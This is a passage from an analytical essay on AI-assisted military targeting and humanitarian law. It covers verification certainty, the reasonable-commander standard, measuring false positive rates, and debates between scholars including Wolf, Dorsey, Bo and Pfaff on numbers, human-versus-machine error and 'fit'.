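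Another scholar, Adil Haque, requires the evidence that a person is a lawful target to be substantial or reliable enough to justify forming a belief at all, and to clearly outweigh the evidence that the person is protected. The certainty he requires rises with the risk to civilians. Under this test, an alert that is probably right could still be insufficient if the unit has checked only three similar alerts.

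Schmitt and Schauss reject any fixed threshold and argue that the necessary certainty depends on the situation. That seems the best reading of current law, but it makes it hard to say in advance whether a particular output is good enough.

### The reasonable commander

Lawyers generally judge an attack by what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time. A strike that kills civilians can therefore be an honest and lawful mistake, and hitting a real launcher doesn't excuse a commander who attacked on a guess.

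What the commander should have known also matters. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, apply this test to the Minab strike, where analysts had flagged problems with the school's record. Measured error rates can also be part of what a commander should have known. If a unit's own checks show that only 31 percent of its alerts in snow are right, its commander can't reasonably treat a new alert in snow as 67 percent likely to be right.

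Woodcock and Dorsey also warn that as fast, software-driven targeting becomes normal, lawyers and commanders may come to accept less checking as "feasible" and more civilian harm as a reasonable mistake. If every army checks each target for 20 seconds, a commander who does the same may look reasonable. Comparing commanders only with their peers would therefore be a weak safeguard.

### Wolf's argument for measuring errors first

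Wolf starts from the purpose of the duty to verify, which is to make mistaken attacks on civilians less likely. Officials may cause such mistakes by wrongly deciding that a whole class of people is a lawful target, or by choosing a poor method or poor signs for recognising its members. The software or its operator may then misclassify someone, or confuse a correctly classified person with somebody else when locating them.

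Wolf concludes that the duty has to cover every stage, because a failure at one can undo careful work at another. In one example, officers study a factory thoroughly and correctly decide that it is a military objective. To protect the pilots, they order an attack from so high up that the crews can't tell the factory from similar civilian ones, and the bombs hit the wrong building.

Next, Wolf considers systems that recognise targets by indirect signs. A uniform is usually a strong sign that someone belongs to an army, but changing phones often is only a weak sign of membership in an armed group. Combining many weak signs can make a classification more reliable, but some errors will remain. The first possible precaution is therefore to establish the false positive rate.

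That rate helps with two decisions. If it is extremely high and human reviewers don't correct the errors, using the system may amount to an indiscriminate attack, which is unlawful. If the rate is lower, it shows how much good a further precaution could do. Suppose a more complex model would halve the errors but delay the operation. If 20 of every 100 proposed targets are wrong, it would prevent 10 mistakes per 100 proposals. If only 1 in 100 is wrong, it would prevent one mistake per 200 proposals.

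States usually define "feasible" precautions as those that are practicable or practically possible, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. Wolf interprets this to mean that a precaution is feasible when its humanitarian benefits outweigh its military disadvantages. These disadvantages can include delay, extra staff, greater danger to troops and real targets that escape. The comparison applies only to precautions, so a state can't use military disadvantage to justify deliberately attacking civilians.

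Suppose a system proposes 1,000 targets and 100 are wrong. A second analyst would catch 60 of the mistakes but also reject 45 real targets, and would need 20 minutes per case, or 333 hours in total. The commander has to weigh the 60 prevented mistakes against the 45 lost targets and the analyst's time. Without an error rate, the commander wouldn't know whether the review would prevent 60 mistakes or one.

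Wolf's comparison has the same difficulty as the cost rule, because there is no agreed way to weigh civilian lives against military disadvantages. Some lawyers may also reject this reading of "feasible". But the case for measuring errors doesn't require weighing the two exactly. A unit can spread the cost of one good test over thousands of outputs, so an army that uses a system for months would struggle to show that testing it wasn't feasible.

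### Whether figures displace judgement

In *Proportionality under Pressure*, Dorsey (2025) objects to the growing role of numbers in these decisions, mainly in assessing proportionality. The proportionality rule prohibits attacks that may be expected to cause civilian harm excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. Dorsey warns that software may reduce this assessment to "mere numerical computations" and push aside the ethical and legal reasoning it requires.

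Dorsey gives the example of the non-combatant casualty cutoff value, the number of expected civilian deaths above which an American commander had to seek higher approval. The cutoff doesn't determine whether a strike is lawful, but if it is ten, an estimate of eight can start to look acceptable before anyone has asked what the strike would achieve. Officers could likewise treat 96 percent certainty as permission to attack if the threshold were 95 percent.

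The cost rule is open to this objection too. The 95 percent figure comes entirely from someone's judgement that a wrong strike is 19 times worse than an omission, although it looks like a technical result. Schmitt and Schauss express their own approach in formulas, but they warn against treating targeting as a mechanical calculation.

However, leaving out the error rate doesn't remove the risk of mistakes, and a commander without the figure may assume that the system is much more reliable than it is. Wolf's argument supports this reply, since nobody can judge the benefit of another check without some idea of how many errors it would catch.

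Dorsey's objection is stronger against numbers that purport to settle a value judgement, such as how many deaths are excessive, than against measurements of fact, such as how often the detector mistakes cranes for launchers. To reflect this difference, a headquarters could use a low probability to block a strike but never a high one to authorise it. Staff would still have to explain in words why the attack was lawful and worth carrying out. This wouldn't fully prevent people from treating the cutoff as a target, particularly under time pressure.

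### Fewer errors than people

Some supporters of military AI argue that a system is acceptable if it makes fewer mistakes than people. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller made a version of this argument in 2023 about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human involvement. *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025) summarises Heller's view that such weapons would avoid many human biases and emotions and so become more accurate. Heller also argues that gaps in criminal responsibility for the weapons' mistakes matter only if they are larger than the gaps with human soldiers.

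Bo replies that the comparison lacks a human baseline, because statistics on human targeting errors are missing. States also haven't agreed what error rate would be unacceptable, and a rate measured on test data may not apply in a new battle. Recognising an object is also only part of the legal task, since a system that identifies fighters well may still fail to notice that one is wounded or surrendering.

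Bo's most important criticism is that people and software produce many errors together. For example, programmers choose the training data, the software proposes a target, and an officer approves it under time pressure. If the strike kills a civilian, counting the error as either "human" or "machine" leaves out part of how it happened.

The lack of a baseline matters less for narrow tasks. The reported tests of Maven against human analysts and the Air Force's planning experiments show that researchers can compare people and software on the same kind of problem. The results went in opposite directions, so a general claim that either people or software perform better has little support. Bo's criticism still holds for real attacks, where the ground truth is often missing.

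A lower error rate can also come with more mistakes in total. Suppose staff approve 100 strikes without software, and 10 percent are wrong. With software they approve 500, and 5 percent are wrong. The error rate has halved, but the number of wrong strikes has risen from 10 to 25. Whether the extra strikes are worth it depends on what the additional correct ones achieve, and the error rate doesn't measure that.

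Even a fair comparison between software and people wouldn't settle the legal question. Suppose software is wrong in 4 percent of cases and people in 8 percent, but people who check the software's results reduce the errors to 2 percent. The software is more accurate than people working alone, but using it without the human check would double the errors from 2 to 4 percent. If the check is feasible, the duty to verify requires it.

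The comparison is still useful for choosing a method. Wolf notes that software doesn't necessarily produce more false positives than people do, and treats the choice of method as itself a precaution. On that reasoning, if people using software cause less civilian harm than people alone, a commander may have a duty to use it. The relevant test would compare whole teams with and without the software, and count both the wrong attacks and the real targets each team misses.

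### Pfaff's case for fit

Most of these calculations require outputs that are either right or wrong. In *From Reliability to Fit*, a US Army War College commentary, Pfaff (2026) argues that reliability is a good basis for trust in a system that identifies enemy vehicles, because someone can in principle check the answers. It is much less helpful for plans and for predictions of enemy intentions. A plan can fail even if it was the best one available, or succeed even if it relied on a coincidence in the data.

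Pfaff borrows a distinction between puzzles and mysteries from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. More data can help solve a puzzle because it has a right answer, but it can't remove the uncertainty from a mystery, which has no objectively correct solution. Locating a launcher is a puzzle, while deciding how to respond to an enemy whose plans are still changing is closer to a mystery. A commander can't decide whether to follow a model's recommended response just from how often the model has located launchers correctly.

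Pfaff proposes asking how well the whole arrangement of people, software and data fits the situation. This has three parts:

| Kind of fit | What the staff would assess |
|---|---|
| Representational | Whether the system finds the relevant information and presents it accurately and clearly, without too much effort or delay |
| Inferential | Whether people and software together produce plausible explanations that suit the context |
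| Adaptive | Whether those explanations support timely decisions, and whether feedback leads to better ones |

Staff would repeat the assessment in each round of decisions and look for signs that their understanding no longer matches events. In *Fighting with Data* (2026), Pfaff illustrates this with armoured vehicles in a valley. They are too spread out for a defence and too irregularly placed for an attack. The staff consider whether the formation is a feint or protects something valuable, such as air defences. They search for radio signals and supply vehicles that would support either explanation, and revise their view as evidence arrives.

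This is a sensible way to handle an ambiguous situation, and Pfaff presents it as a complement to reliability. But "fit" is harder to measure than an error rate. Two staffs could disagree about whether an explanation is plausible, and a confident staff could judge its own reasoning too generously.

Pfaff may also dismiss reliability too early for some predictions. It may be impossible to call a whole plan correct or incorrect, but a plan often contains claims that staff can check later, such as "the enemy reserve will move north within 48 hours". A tool that is poorly calibrated on such claims deserves less trust when it recommends a plan that depends on them.

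Pfaff compares a good system with a predator, which can survive without catching everything it chases. The comparison suits decisions that a commander can correct. Suppose failing to move a reserve unit when it's needed is four times as bad as moving it unnecessarily. Moving it is then justified if the probability that it's needed is above only 20 percent, and the commander can bring it back if new information contradicts the prediction. The comparison is much less suitable for a strike, because feedback may improve the next decision but can't undo the harm to someone the software wrongly identified.
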